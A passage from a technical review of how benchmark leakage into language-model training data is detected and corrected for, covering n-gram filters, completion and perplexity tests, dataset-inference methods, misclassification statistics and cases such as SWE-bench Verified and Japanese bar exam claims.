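The rule therefore leaves in the leaked text that appears most often during training. Removing duplicate documents first may not help, because pages that republish the same question can differ in everything else.

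A program could distinguish such questions from template text by checking which n-grams occur together. Thousands of pages contain the eleven 13-grams that the 100-word exam question takes from Rule 10(b), but hardly any also contain the question's other 77. A page that republishes the question contains all 88. decon benefits from this difference because it measures how much of a question one stretch of text contains, and its score doesn't fall when many other documents contain the same text.

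The second method in *MixtureVitae* ignores wording that a benchmark's test questions share with the benchmark's own training questions. It doesn't depend on how often a question recurs in the training data, so a question republished on 50 sites would still be visible unless its wording also appeared in the benchmark's training questions.

This can also make the filter miss contamination when several questions share the same facts. Bar exams sometimes describe one dispute and then ask several questions about it. If some of those questions are in the benchmark's training set and others are in its test set, the filter ignores the description of the dispute. That leaves only the last line or two of each test question, which may be too short to contain a 13-gram. The paragraph that appeared in 16 items of FaQuAD-NLI could cause the same problem if those items were split between the training and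 test sets.

The list of template phrases in *MixtureVitae* is less likely to hide a whole leak, since a question usually contains more than exam instructions.

*MultiSynt/MT* describes an alternative to counting matches. The researchers translated English web pages into 36 languages to make training data, then trained models with and without n-gram cleaning of the English source. They concluded that benchmark leaks in the source didn't explain why models trained on the translations scored higher than models trained on native text. They considered the contamination risk low enough to release the translations without cleaning.

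Working on the English source makes sense, because a translated benchmark question and an independently translated web page may use different words for the same content. Since the comparison measures the effect on scores, a few false positives matter little. But if cleaning misses reworded leaks, they stay in both models' training data, and the comparison can't show their effect.

### Comparing the published rates

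The rates in these reports range from a few hundredths of a percent to 100 percent. They also count different things.

| Report | What counts as a match | Highest rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | Weighted score of at least 0.85 | 0.026% | Documents in one training dataset |
| *CIDR* | 13 tokens in a row from a solution | 0.22% | Code files |
| *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* | 13 tokens in a row, or a whole shorter text | 22.8% | Items in one part of a benchmark |
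| Weerawardhena and colleagues | Similar embeddings | 100% | Items in one benchmark |

A low share of documents can go with a high share of benchmark items, so these figures don't establish that the 1C benchmark leaked about a hundred times as much as the ones in CIDR. *K2-Horizon* lists 117,227 matches with MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions. That would be enough to match every question eight times, but the matches could also involve a small number of questions that many websites have copied, and the published counts don't show which is the case.

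The measured leakage of a benchmark into a training set can depend on the detection method. The share of HumanEval flagged as leaked into Tülu 3 is zero using shared 8-grams, 46 percent using embeddings and a model's judgment, and 100 percent using embeddings alone. The zero may partly reflect earlier cleaning, since one of Tülu 3's code datasets, judging by its name, had already been decontaminated against HumanEval.

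A rate of zero is especially hard to interpret without a measure of recall. The scan in *K2-Horizon* found no matches with GPQA Diamond. The questions may be absent from the data, but the scan would probably also have found nothing if the data had contained reworded GPQA questions, as Soofi S's training data did.

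## What tests on the model itself can show

Text matching requires access to the training data, which most developers of leading models keep secret. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed training set. Without that data, outsiders can test only the model itself.

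Predictable wording can mislead these tests too, because a model can sometimes guess the wording of an item it has never seen.

### Completing a question from its first part

In a completion test, the tester gives a model the beginning of a benchmark question and compares what it writes next with the real ending. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports this test on seven open models with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Anand gave the models the first 60 percent of each problem's words and flagged a problem if the model's text scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order. When the texts are equally long, the score is the share of their words that belong to this series.

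| Words left to complete | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Short endings are easier to guess, and they produced between 49 and 73 percent of each model's flags.

To measure false positives, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and treated them as unseen. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, none of the models reproduced an ending exactly. Given 80 percent, they reproduced the ending for 8.6 percent of the problems. Three of the models may have been trained on the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2 percent for the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a short request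 such as "Find m+n", which can be all that remains after the first 80 percent.

Anand tested whether the template problem also explains these flags and found that it accounted for only a minority of them. If a model had merely written a stock phrase, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", its text should also match the endings of other problems of similar length. Discounting such matches removed 21 percent of the 384 flags on MATH-500, less than the 30 percent Anand had predicted before the experiment. Most of the other short endings were apparently predictable from the problem itself, for example because the last words repeat a quantity defined earlier.

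The 21 percent figure may not apply to law, because Anand's comparison detects only wording that several items in the benchmark share. A bar exam question that ends by quoting Federal Rule 10(b) might be the only one in its benchmark to do so. A model that learned the rule from court websites could complete the quotation word for word, and the comparison would not identify it as template text.

Medical exam questions have longer stock endings than mathematics problems. Suppose a 100-word question ends with a 15-word stock sentence asking for the most appropriate next step in management. With 80 percent of the question given, 20 words are left. A model that writes the stock sentence but gets the other five words wrong scores 15/20, or 0.75, and the test flags the question. With 60 percent given, getting only the stock sentence right scores 15/40, or 0.375. Anand recommends giving at most 60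 percent and leaving at least 15 words, but here the stock sentence alone would meet the 15-word minimum.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes an early completion test that had no such false alarms on medical questions. GPT-4 reproduced 17 percent of the sampled SQuAD 2.0 questions with 99 percent overlap, but it did not reach even 50 percent overlap on any question from two sets of US medical licensing materials. Those materials were behind a paywall, so the model probably hadn't seen them.

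The beginning of a question can also be template text. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, limits its completion test to questions of more than 150 tokens because shorter ones often begin with generic instructions that give the model too little context.

Anand addresses this by giving the same problem to models from other families and keeping a flag only if their median score is below 0.5. This cut the flag rate from 22.6 to 11.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0 to 1.6 percent for Olmo 3. It should also remove false flags on quoted rules and stock endings, since every large model can complete those. But it would discard a real leak if all the families had trained on it, as they may have with a bar exam question that many study sites have copied.

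### Hidden words, paraphrases and changed names

Other tests give the model most of an item and ask for the rest. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes hiding parts of MMLU questions from six models. DeepSeek-R1 recovered at least part of the hidden answer option in 76.6 percent of cases, but never restored a hidden word in a question exactly. The paper presents this result as a sign of memorisation. Subject knowledge could have the same effect, because the wrong options in an exam are usually plausible, and anyone who knows the field can guess some of their words. The paper's 5 percent baseline for random guessing doesn't account for these knowledge-based guesses.

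The study also reworded the questions. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by an average of 20 percentage points in each. Memorisation would cause such a fall, but so would rewording that made the questions harder, and in law a small difference in wording can decide the answer. Rewording new questions that the models can't have seen would show how much of the fall comes from the rewording alone.

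In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) tests whether a model can reconstruct a question from all its answer choices. The study treats success only as a proxy for memorisation, because the choices can give the question away. If the choices are five antibiotics, the question is probably about treating an infection.

*Reasoners or Translators?* checks for contamination in tax law with a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the option that matches the benchmark's own text. The scoring corrects for lucky guesses and for a model's preference for certain positions in the list, but it can't correct for a preference for conventional legal wording. If the other options are paraphrases that sound less like a statute, a model might pick the original without having seen it before.

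*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes replacing the case names and citations in a question with invented ones, while leaving the facts and reasoning unchanged. Both versions contain the same template text, so that text can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. But equal accuracy doesn't rule out contamination, since a model might recognise a case from its facts.

### How predictable a text is to the model

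A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can calculate the text's perplexity. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Low perplexity means the model assigns the text high probability. Training on a text tends to lower its perplexity, but so does template wording in it. The table shows three invented 100-token items in which the model assigns every template token a probability of 0.9.

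| Item | Template tokens | Probability of each other token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, little template text | 20 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Leaked, little template text | 20 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Clean, mostly template text | 60 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The leak tripled the probability of the second item's distinctive tokens, yet that item has the same perplexity as the clean item with more template text.

Zhou and colleagues tried to detect leaks by perplexity, using 1,300 of the programming items they had labelled by hand. Half of these had leaked into StarCoder's training data. They ranked the items by perplexity under three sizes of StarCoder. Leaks usually made up between 40 and 50 percent of the items with the lowest perplexity, no better than picking items at random.

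The clean half of this set was unusually difficult because its items shared a lot of wording with the training data. The signature search had flagged them, and the annotators had then rejected them. Perplexity might do better on clean items that resemble nothing in the data, but a tester working with contracts or code would face clean items that do. The two halves also came largely from different benchmarks, so differences in the type of text may have affected the ranking.

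Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on leak detection and tested several probability methods themselves. On data that models had trained on, these methods did little better than guessing. One method in the review replaces words with synonyms and checks whether the model finds the original text much more probable. They point out that the original may score higher only because the synonym is rarer. Changing "null and void" to "null and empty" in a contract would make the text less probable to almost any model, whether or not it had seen that contract.

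### Three tests on whole datasets

Evidence too weak to show whether a model was trained on a single item can add up over a whole dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared three methods that use this idea, testing them on 25 models, seven of them medical. In 335 evaluations where it was known whether the model had trained on the data, the methods gave the correct answer in 201, or 60 percent.

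LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with a reference set that the model was certainly not trained on. It calculates several measures of predictability for each text and uses half of the texts to learn how to weight them. It then uses the weighted measures to check whether the other half of the suspect texts are more predictable to the model than the reference texts. If they are, this is evidence that the model was trained on the suspect dataset only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

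The two sets of questions often aren't alike. The method flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of OLMo 2 tested, although OLMo 2 had not trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions may differ in difficulty, style or construction. Old and new bar exam questions could also differ. If the old ones quote more rules, they will be more predictable to any model.

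Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own reference set. A language model trains on part of the suspect texts and then writes new endings for the rest. One classifier tries to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and a second also uses the tested model's predictability scores. If the second classifier does better, the method treats this as evidence that the tested model trained on the real texts.

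With 2,000 documents per dataset, the generated endings were easy to recognise from the text alone, and the method was right in only 12 of 32 evaluations. When the generator was trained on nearly all of each dataset, the method was right in 23. GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions were too few to run the method, so HumanEval's 164 problems would also be too few, as would, probably, CUAD's 500 or so contracts.

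CoDeC checks whether giving a model one text from a dataset as an example helps it predict another. With unfamiliar data, the example usually helps because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. The score is the share of texts for which the example lowers the model's confidence, and a score above 0.8 counts as strong evidence of contamination.

But a model trained on other copies of a hospital's form or a standard lease gains little from an example, even if the particular document was not in its training data. Zarzecki and colleagues found a similar effect in four parts of the Pile, a public training collection. They tested four Pythia models, which were trained on one portion of each part but not on the portion held out for testing. CoDeC scored above 0.8 on the held-out texts in all 16 cases, which looked like a leak even though the models had only been trained on similar text. For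 proceedings of the European Parliament, the scores were between 0.96 and 0.98.

The overall figure of 60 percent is even weaker than it looks. The last column below, calculated from the study's labels, shows the result of always answering "not trained".

| Method | Correct | Correct if the answer were always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 (67%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 (60%) |
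| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 (67%) |
| All | 201 of 335 (60%) | 220 (66%) |

CoDeC's total suffers from its inconclusive scores, which count as errors here.

With the medical models, LLM Dataset Inference usually failed to detect training data, the opposite of its weakness on MMLU and DROP. It recognised only four of the 14 cases in which a model had trained on a benchmark's training questions, and it missed MedQA every time. It did correctly clear the test questions of MedQA and MedMCQA for all seven models, so shared exam phrasing caused no false alarms. Stock phrases should largely cancel out when both sets come from the same exam.

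### How large a leak has to be

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest leak that such a test can be expected to find. Let m be the number of benchmark items tested. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. For a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the leak, the smallest detectable share of leaked items is about

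α = 2.486 / (e√m)

| Items tested | Weak signal (e = 0.2) | Stronger signal (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 97% | 39% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 56% | 22% |
| 14,000 (MMLU) | 11% | 4% |

These figures are rough, because sample sizes based on the formula failed in all nine cases that passed the study's validity checks. They still show that a test on a small benchmark could easily miss a substantial leak.

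Template text makes detection harder when some items are mostly template and others have hardly any, because the perplexities of clean items then vary widely. Doubling the standard deviation halves e, so the test needs a leak twice as large, or a benchmark with four times as many items, to detect it.

### Writing out other test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which predictable wording is much less likely to cause a false positive. It uses base models, which have had general training but no chatbot training. The model receives a few solved examples and one test question. The researchers let it keep writing after its answer and check whether the extra text contains other questions from the same benchmark. No part of those questions was in the input, so the model can't be completing a sentence it was given.

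A match requires the model to reproduce the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with differences only in capitalization and spacing. For a programming task, the reference answer is the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count. The table gives the share of each benchmark that four base models reproduced.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
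|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four problems and their solutions in the benchmark's order. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble". Guessing can't plausibly explain this. The researchers also recalculate the models' scores with the leaked items marked wrong.

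The study makes an exception for WinoGrande, whose items come in pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, a surgeon gets either the "easier" or the "harder" cases. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, and all four models matched a similar share of the benchmark, so the study doesn't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

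Some legal benchmarks would need a similar exception. A model given a few LawBench questions about the exact wording of provisions could continue with the next article of the same law and quote it correctly because it learned the text from the published statute. If the benchmark also included that article, the match would satisfy even the strict rule.

The researchers also looked for signs that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, knew the hidden tests that grade its work. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and the hidden tests check the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them. The ranges could have leaked from the tests, but harmony textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices. The study also cites an experiment in which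 Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. The model they tested kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain by general knowledge.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

A model that writes out a test item has almost certainly trained on it, but a model may also have trained on items it can't write out. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced a text word for word only after it appeared repeatedly in their training data. A question that appeared once could still have helped a model that can't reproduce it.

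The strict matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 98.8 percent of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the reference solution in only 6.1 percent of cases. The second figure alone would badly understate how many questions had leaked. For MMLU, each run also stopped after 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few questions.

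Reworded leaks are a problem for every test that looks for exact wording. Soofi S, the German model that trained on reworded GPQA questions, could reproduce its training data perfectly without producing any question in its original wording. Shihab and colleagues added benchmark items to a small model's training data and found that paraphrases left a weaker signal than exact copies.

Later training can also remove the signs of a leak. Anand cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and completed the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of them. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of that model, did so for only 2.6 percent. The later model may have kept the skill gained from the problems while losing their exact wording, although Anand's experiment can't establish this.

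*KMMMU* reports that three leading models usually didn't try to continue a question faithfully, even when the prompt gave the exam's name and year. When a model doesn't attempt the task, a low match rate is weak evidence of what it remembers.

The medical results give an idea of how little a negative result should change a reader's mind. LLM Dataset Inference missed 10 of the 14 real exposures and raised no false alarms on the 14 unseen sets. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model trained on a benchmark, and the test then finds nothing. At those error rates, the chance falls only to

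(10/14) / (10/14 + 1) ≈ 42%

The models in that study were exposed to entire sets of training questions. A leak of a few dozen test questions would be harder to detect, so a negative result would be even weaker evidence against one.

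## What the error rates mean for claims about ability

If a check flags 8 percent of a benchmark, the share that leaked could be higher or lower, because some flagged items are clean and some leaks go unflagged. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their standard correction also works for benchmarks.

### From flagged items to leaked items

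The correction uses recall (R) along with specificity (S), which is the share of clean items that the check leaves unflagged. Let λ be the share of items that leaked. The flagged items consist of the leaks the check caught and the clean items it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = Rλ + (1 − S)(1 − λ)

Solving for λ gives

λ = (flagged share + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Suppose a check with a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 80 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The estimated leak rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.55, or about 5.5 percent. That is about 55 leaked items, of which the check caught 33 and missed 22. The other 47 flags are false.

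*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. The test was positive for 5.3 percent of them, and the corrected rate is 2.4 percent. But the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

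A benchmark check has the same weakness. Suppose a developer measures recall on m planted leaks and specificity on r items known to be clean, such as questions written after the training data ends. With n benchmark items, f for the flagged share and J for R + S − 1, the variance of the estimated leak rate is

[f(1 − f)/n + R(1 − R)λ²/m + S(1 − S)(1 − λ)²/r] / J²

With 50 planted leaks and 200 clean items, the 95 percent interval for the example runs from −7 to 116 leaked items, so the benchmark may not have leaked at all. Raising the number of clean items to 5,000 narrows the interval to between 20 and 89. Planting more leaks would hardly help, because the recall term is already small.

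### When the correction breaks down

The same 80 flags can mean very different things. The table shows the estimated number of leaked items at other error rates.

| Specificity | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79 | 119 | 368 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 55 | 200 |
| 0.93 | 12 | 19 | 77 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −25 | −40 | −200 |

At a specificity of 0.92, false positives alone would account for all 80 flags. In the middle column, lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 reduces the estimated number of leaks by about two-thirds. Few developers know their specificity to within two percentage points, least of all for contracts or exam questions with stock phrasing.

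*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions for a usable estimate. The flagged share must be at least 1 − S, where S is the specificity, or the estimate is negative. It must be at most the recall, R, or the estimate exceeds 100 percent. Recall must be greater than 1 − S, or the check is no better than flagging items at random. Researchers often replace an impossible estimate with 0 or 100 percent, but for a benchmark a negative estimate may just come from measuring specificity on the wrong kind of text. In the paper's nearly one million simulated datasets, most of the traditional confidence intervals were too narrow, while Bayesian intervals and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel performed as intended.

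Reworded leaks can easily violate the third condition. In the Olmo 3 study, a 13-gram filter caught only 0.1 percent of the confirmed MBPP duplicates. If such a filter wrongly flags even 1 percent of clean items, a flagged item is less likely to be a reworded leak than an unflagged one.

Low recall also makes a result of zero almost meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a language model that finds about a fifth of the faults in the work of automated transaction agents. The model reported no faults in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that such a result is uninformative about the true rate. The MBPP filter is a more extreme case. If each of 500 items had leaked once in reworded form, and the filter had a 0.1 percent chance of catching each, it would flag nothing about 61 percent of the time.

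The error rates also have to come from the same kind of material as the benchmark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the marks one language model gives another. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer who measures a check's error rates on mathematics problems and applies them to bar exam questions could go wrong in the same way.

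### Why the visible score gap is too small

Many developers compare a model's scores on flagged and unflagged items and are reassured by a small gap. Suppose the model in the example scores 95 percent on leaked items and 70 percent on clean ones. The flagged group contains 33 leaked and 47 clean items, so its score is about 80 percent. The unflagged group contains 22 leaked and 898 clean items, so its score is about 71 percent. The gap between flagged and unflagged items is about 10 points, although the gap between leaked and clean items is 25.

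Each group's score exceeds the clean score by the true gap times the group's share of leaked items. For the flagged group that share is the precision (P), here 41 percent. For the unflagged group it is the share of missed leaks (M), here 2.4 percent. Therefore

visible gap = true gap × (P − M)

which is 25 × 0.385, or 9.6 points. When leaks are rare, M is close to zero, and dividing the visible gap by the audited precision gives a reasonable first correction.

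The same arithmetic applies to studies of workplace hazards. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives an example in which a fifth of workers face a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50 percent. If researchers identify the exposed workers with recall and specificity both at 80 percent, the increase they observe is only about 20 percent.

*Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a paper on vaccine studies, derives that specificity has the larger effect on bias when few people are vaccinated, and recall when most are. In the benchmark example, where few items leaked, raising recall from 0.6 to 0.9 would widen the visible gap only to about 13 points, while raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would widen it to about 19. If most of a benchmark had leaked, missed leaks would shrink the visible gap more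 than false alarms would.

Chance can also hide a gap. With only 80 flagged items, the 95 percent interval for the visible gap runs from about 0 to 19 points.

However, a large true gap can inflate the overall score only slightly. The model in the example scores 71.4 percent on the whole benchmark, 1.4 points more than it would without leaks. Dropping the flagged items lowers the score to 70.6 percent, which removes a little over half of the inflation.

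This assumes that the clean items the check flags are as difficult as the other clean items. If the model scored only 54 percent on the 47 falsely flagged items, the visible gap would disappear, even though the leaks still raised the score on leaked items by 25 points. The assumption is doubtful in domains with a lot of template text, because the false positives there are mostly items with stock wording.

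### What false positives cost

A false positive in a search of the training data means discarding a document the model could have learned from. One filter removed 3,827 medical training questions because each shared a 13-gram with a test question, but nobody has audited those matches. If their precision were 29 percent, as it was for the programming benchmarks, the filter would have discarded about 2,700 clean questions, or 9 percent of the training set.

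Removing flagged items from a benchmark changes what it measures. Suppose a legal benchmark has 1,000 questions, none of which leaked. A model scores 90 percent on the 200 that quote a statute, since the quotation supplies the rule, and 75 percent on the other 800, for an overall score of 78 percent. If a contamination check wrongly flags 100 of the questions with quotations, the model scores 90 percent on the flagged questions and 76.7 percent on the remaining 900. The developer might conclude from this 13-point gap that the model had memorised the flagged questions.

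Running a second model that definitely hadn't trained on the suspect data would test that conclusion. If the second model has the same gap, the flagged questions are probably easier. For example, removing flagged items from the code-retrieval benchmark for 1C:Enterprise lowered the score of an outside model but not that of the developers' own.

False positives can also make a whole field's results look doubtful. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes a web search for nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The search flagged 13.8 percent of all questions and 12.7 percent of those in professional subjects. It flagged 33.3 percent in medical genetics, but that is three questions out of nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. Finding a question on the web also doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

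The paper estimates that removing the contaminated questions would lower reported accuracy in science and mathematics by about 5.4 points. The search flagged 18.1 percent of these questions, so for accuracy to fall that much, a model would have to score about 30 points (5.4/0.181) higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. This is impossible for a model with an overall score above about 76 percent, because it would have to score more than 100 percent on the flagged questions.

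### How few problems the APPS comparison rests on

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap directly on APPS, using leaks that their annotators confirmed. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4 percent of the leaked test problems per attempt and 0.9 percent of the others. Zhou and colleagues present this difference as evidence that leakage has a substantial impact.

The paper doesn't report how many leaked test problems there were. Assuming three attempts per problem, the published percentages fit only 45 or 90. The more likely number is 45, because the paper reports 108 leaks in all of APPS, and only half of the problems in APPS are for testing. If there were 45, StarCoder-7B solved six leaked problems at least once, and the two smaller models solved five each.

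Six successes are still too many to attribute to chance. If the leaked problems were no easier for the model than the others, it should have solved about one of the 45 leaked problems, and it would solve six or more less than one time in a thousand. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Within three attempts, the model solved 13.3 percent of the leaked problems and 2.2 percent of the others, a ratio of six, and the small sample is compatible with a ratio anywhere from about two to twelve.

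The success rates after one, two and three attempts were 4.4, 8.9 and 13.3 percent. With three attempts per problem, these equal increases mean the model solved each of the six problems only once. A model that had memorised a solution would probably have produced it more often.

The leaked problems may also have been easier. Many of the matching files came from repositories of LeetCode solutions, and people may be more likely to publish answers to popular or simple exercises. APPS labels its problems by difficulty, so comparing leaked and other problems within one level would have helped control for this. In any case, the 45 leaked problems are less than 1 percent of the test set and raise the overall score only from about 0.90 to 0.93 percent.

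How much contamination raises scores also depends on what leaked. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took code and descriptions from the training data of StarCoder and LLaMA and compared the models' results on these with their results on altered versions. When a description and its code had appeared together in training, scores for writing code were between 5.6 and 21.8 percent higher than on the altered versions. Scores did not differ significantly when only one of the two had appeared, or when both had appeared separately.

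A check that counts every match with a question or an answer as a leak could therefore find no score gap even if every match were genuine. But the scores in this study measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, not whether a program works. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of ordinary-language text that did find an effect from seeing only questions or only answers, so the result may not hold for law or medicine.

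### Marking leaked items wrong

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the test that made base models write out other benchmark items for a stricter correction, the Anti-Hack score. This is a model's benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong and the total number of items unchanged. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5 falls from 80.01 to 75.03, and the other two lose about 1.5 points or less.

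The Anti-Hack score can badly understate ability because it gives no credit for leaked items, including those the model could have solved without having seen them. If nine-tenths of a benchmark leaked, even a perfect programmer would score only 10 percent. The last two columns below follow from the published scores and leak rates for ERNIE-5.5-Flash.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Highest possible Anti-Hack score | Score on items with no detected leak |
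|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.00 | 3.66 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 14.6 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 19.9 | 86% |

The model solved all six HumanEval problems without a detected leak, so an Anti-Hack score of 3.66 is the best it could have achieved. This doesn't prove it can program. A model that could solve 60 percent of such problems would get six out of six about one time in twenty. The six problems may also be contaminated. HumanEval+ has the same questions, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out all but two of them, so it must have reproduced at least four of the six questions without the original solutions.

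Missed leaks make the Anti-Hack score too high, while false positives and leaked items that the model could have solved anyway make it too low. The study doesn't treat matches with WinoGrande, the benchmark of paired sentences, as evidence of a leak, but these matches still seem to lower the models' scores. If the average weights all 20 benchmarks equally, the other 19 can account for a drop of at most 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the reported drop is 1.5.

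Testing a model on altered tasks avoids the errors that come from labelling tasks as contaminated beforehand. The same study repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The altered tasks could be harder, so the drops would be more informative if compared with results from people or from a model that had never seen the originals.

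### OpenAI's decision on SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

Engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. Some tests accept only one way of writing the solution, and others check for features missing from the task description. A model that failed all the faulty tasks and solved everything else would score about 84 percent, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent.

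OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

The researchers then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, accepted fix and tests. One model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

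Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and produced the two-line fix, but a good programmer might write much the same lines. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that was in the astronomy library Astropy until the fix removed it, which shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash received little more than the task's ID and gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames, along with its line numbers, which is much harder to explain as a guess.

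The models could have learned all of this from later versions of the public repositories. That makes little difference to the score, since those versions contain the answers. The evidence is a good reason to distrust small improvements on the benchmark. It isn't enough to calculate a corrected score, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks showed strong contamination or how much those tasks raised any model's score.

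OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. The best models had reached 80.3 percent by then, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Part of the explanation is overly lenient tests, which reviewers found in 4 to 9 percent of the benchmark. Lucky guesses or earlier exposure could explain the rest, but the audit doesn't separate the two.

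### Claims about legal exams

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a small open model for Japanese law had passed the multiple-choice section of the bar exam for 2024, 2025 and 2026, scoring 129, 120 and 130 points out of 175. None of Shin's training material came from those years, but the model builds on Qwen3.8-27B, whose training data is secret.

Shin checked for leaks by comparing the untuned model's scores on old and new papers. Without access to legal texts, it scored between 69 and 94 points on the papers from 2019 to 2023, and 88 on the 2026 paper. Shin argues that the model should have done better on the older papers if it had memorised them.

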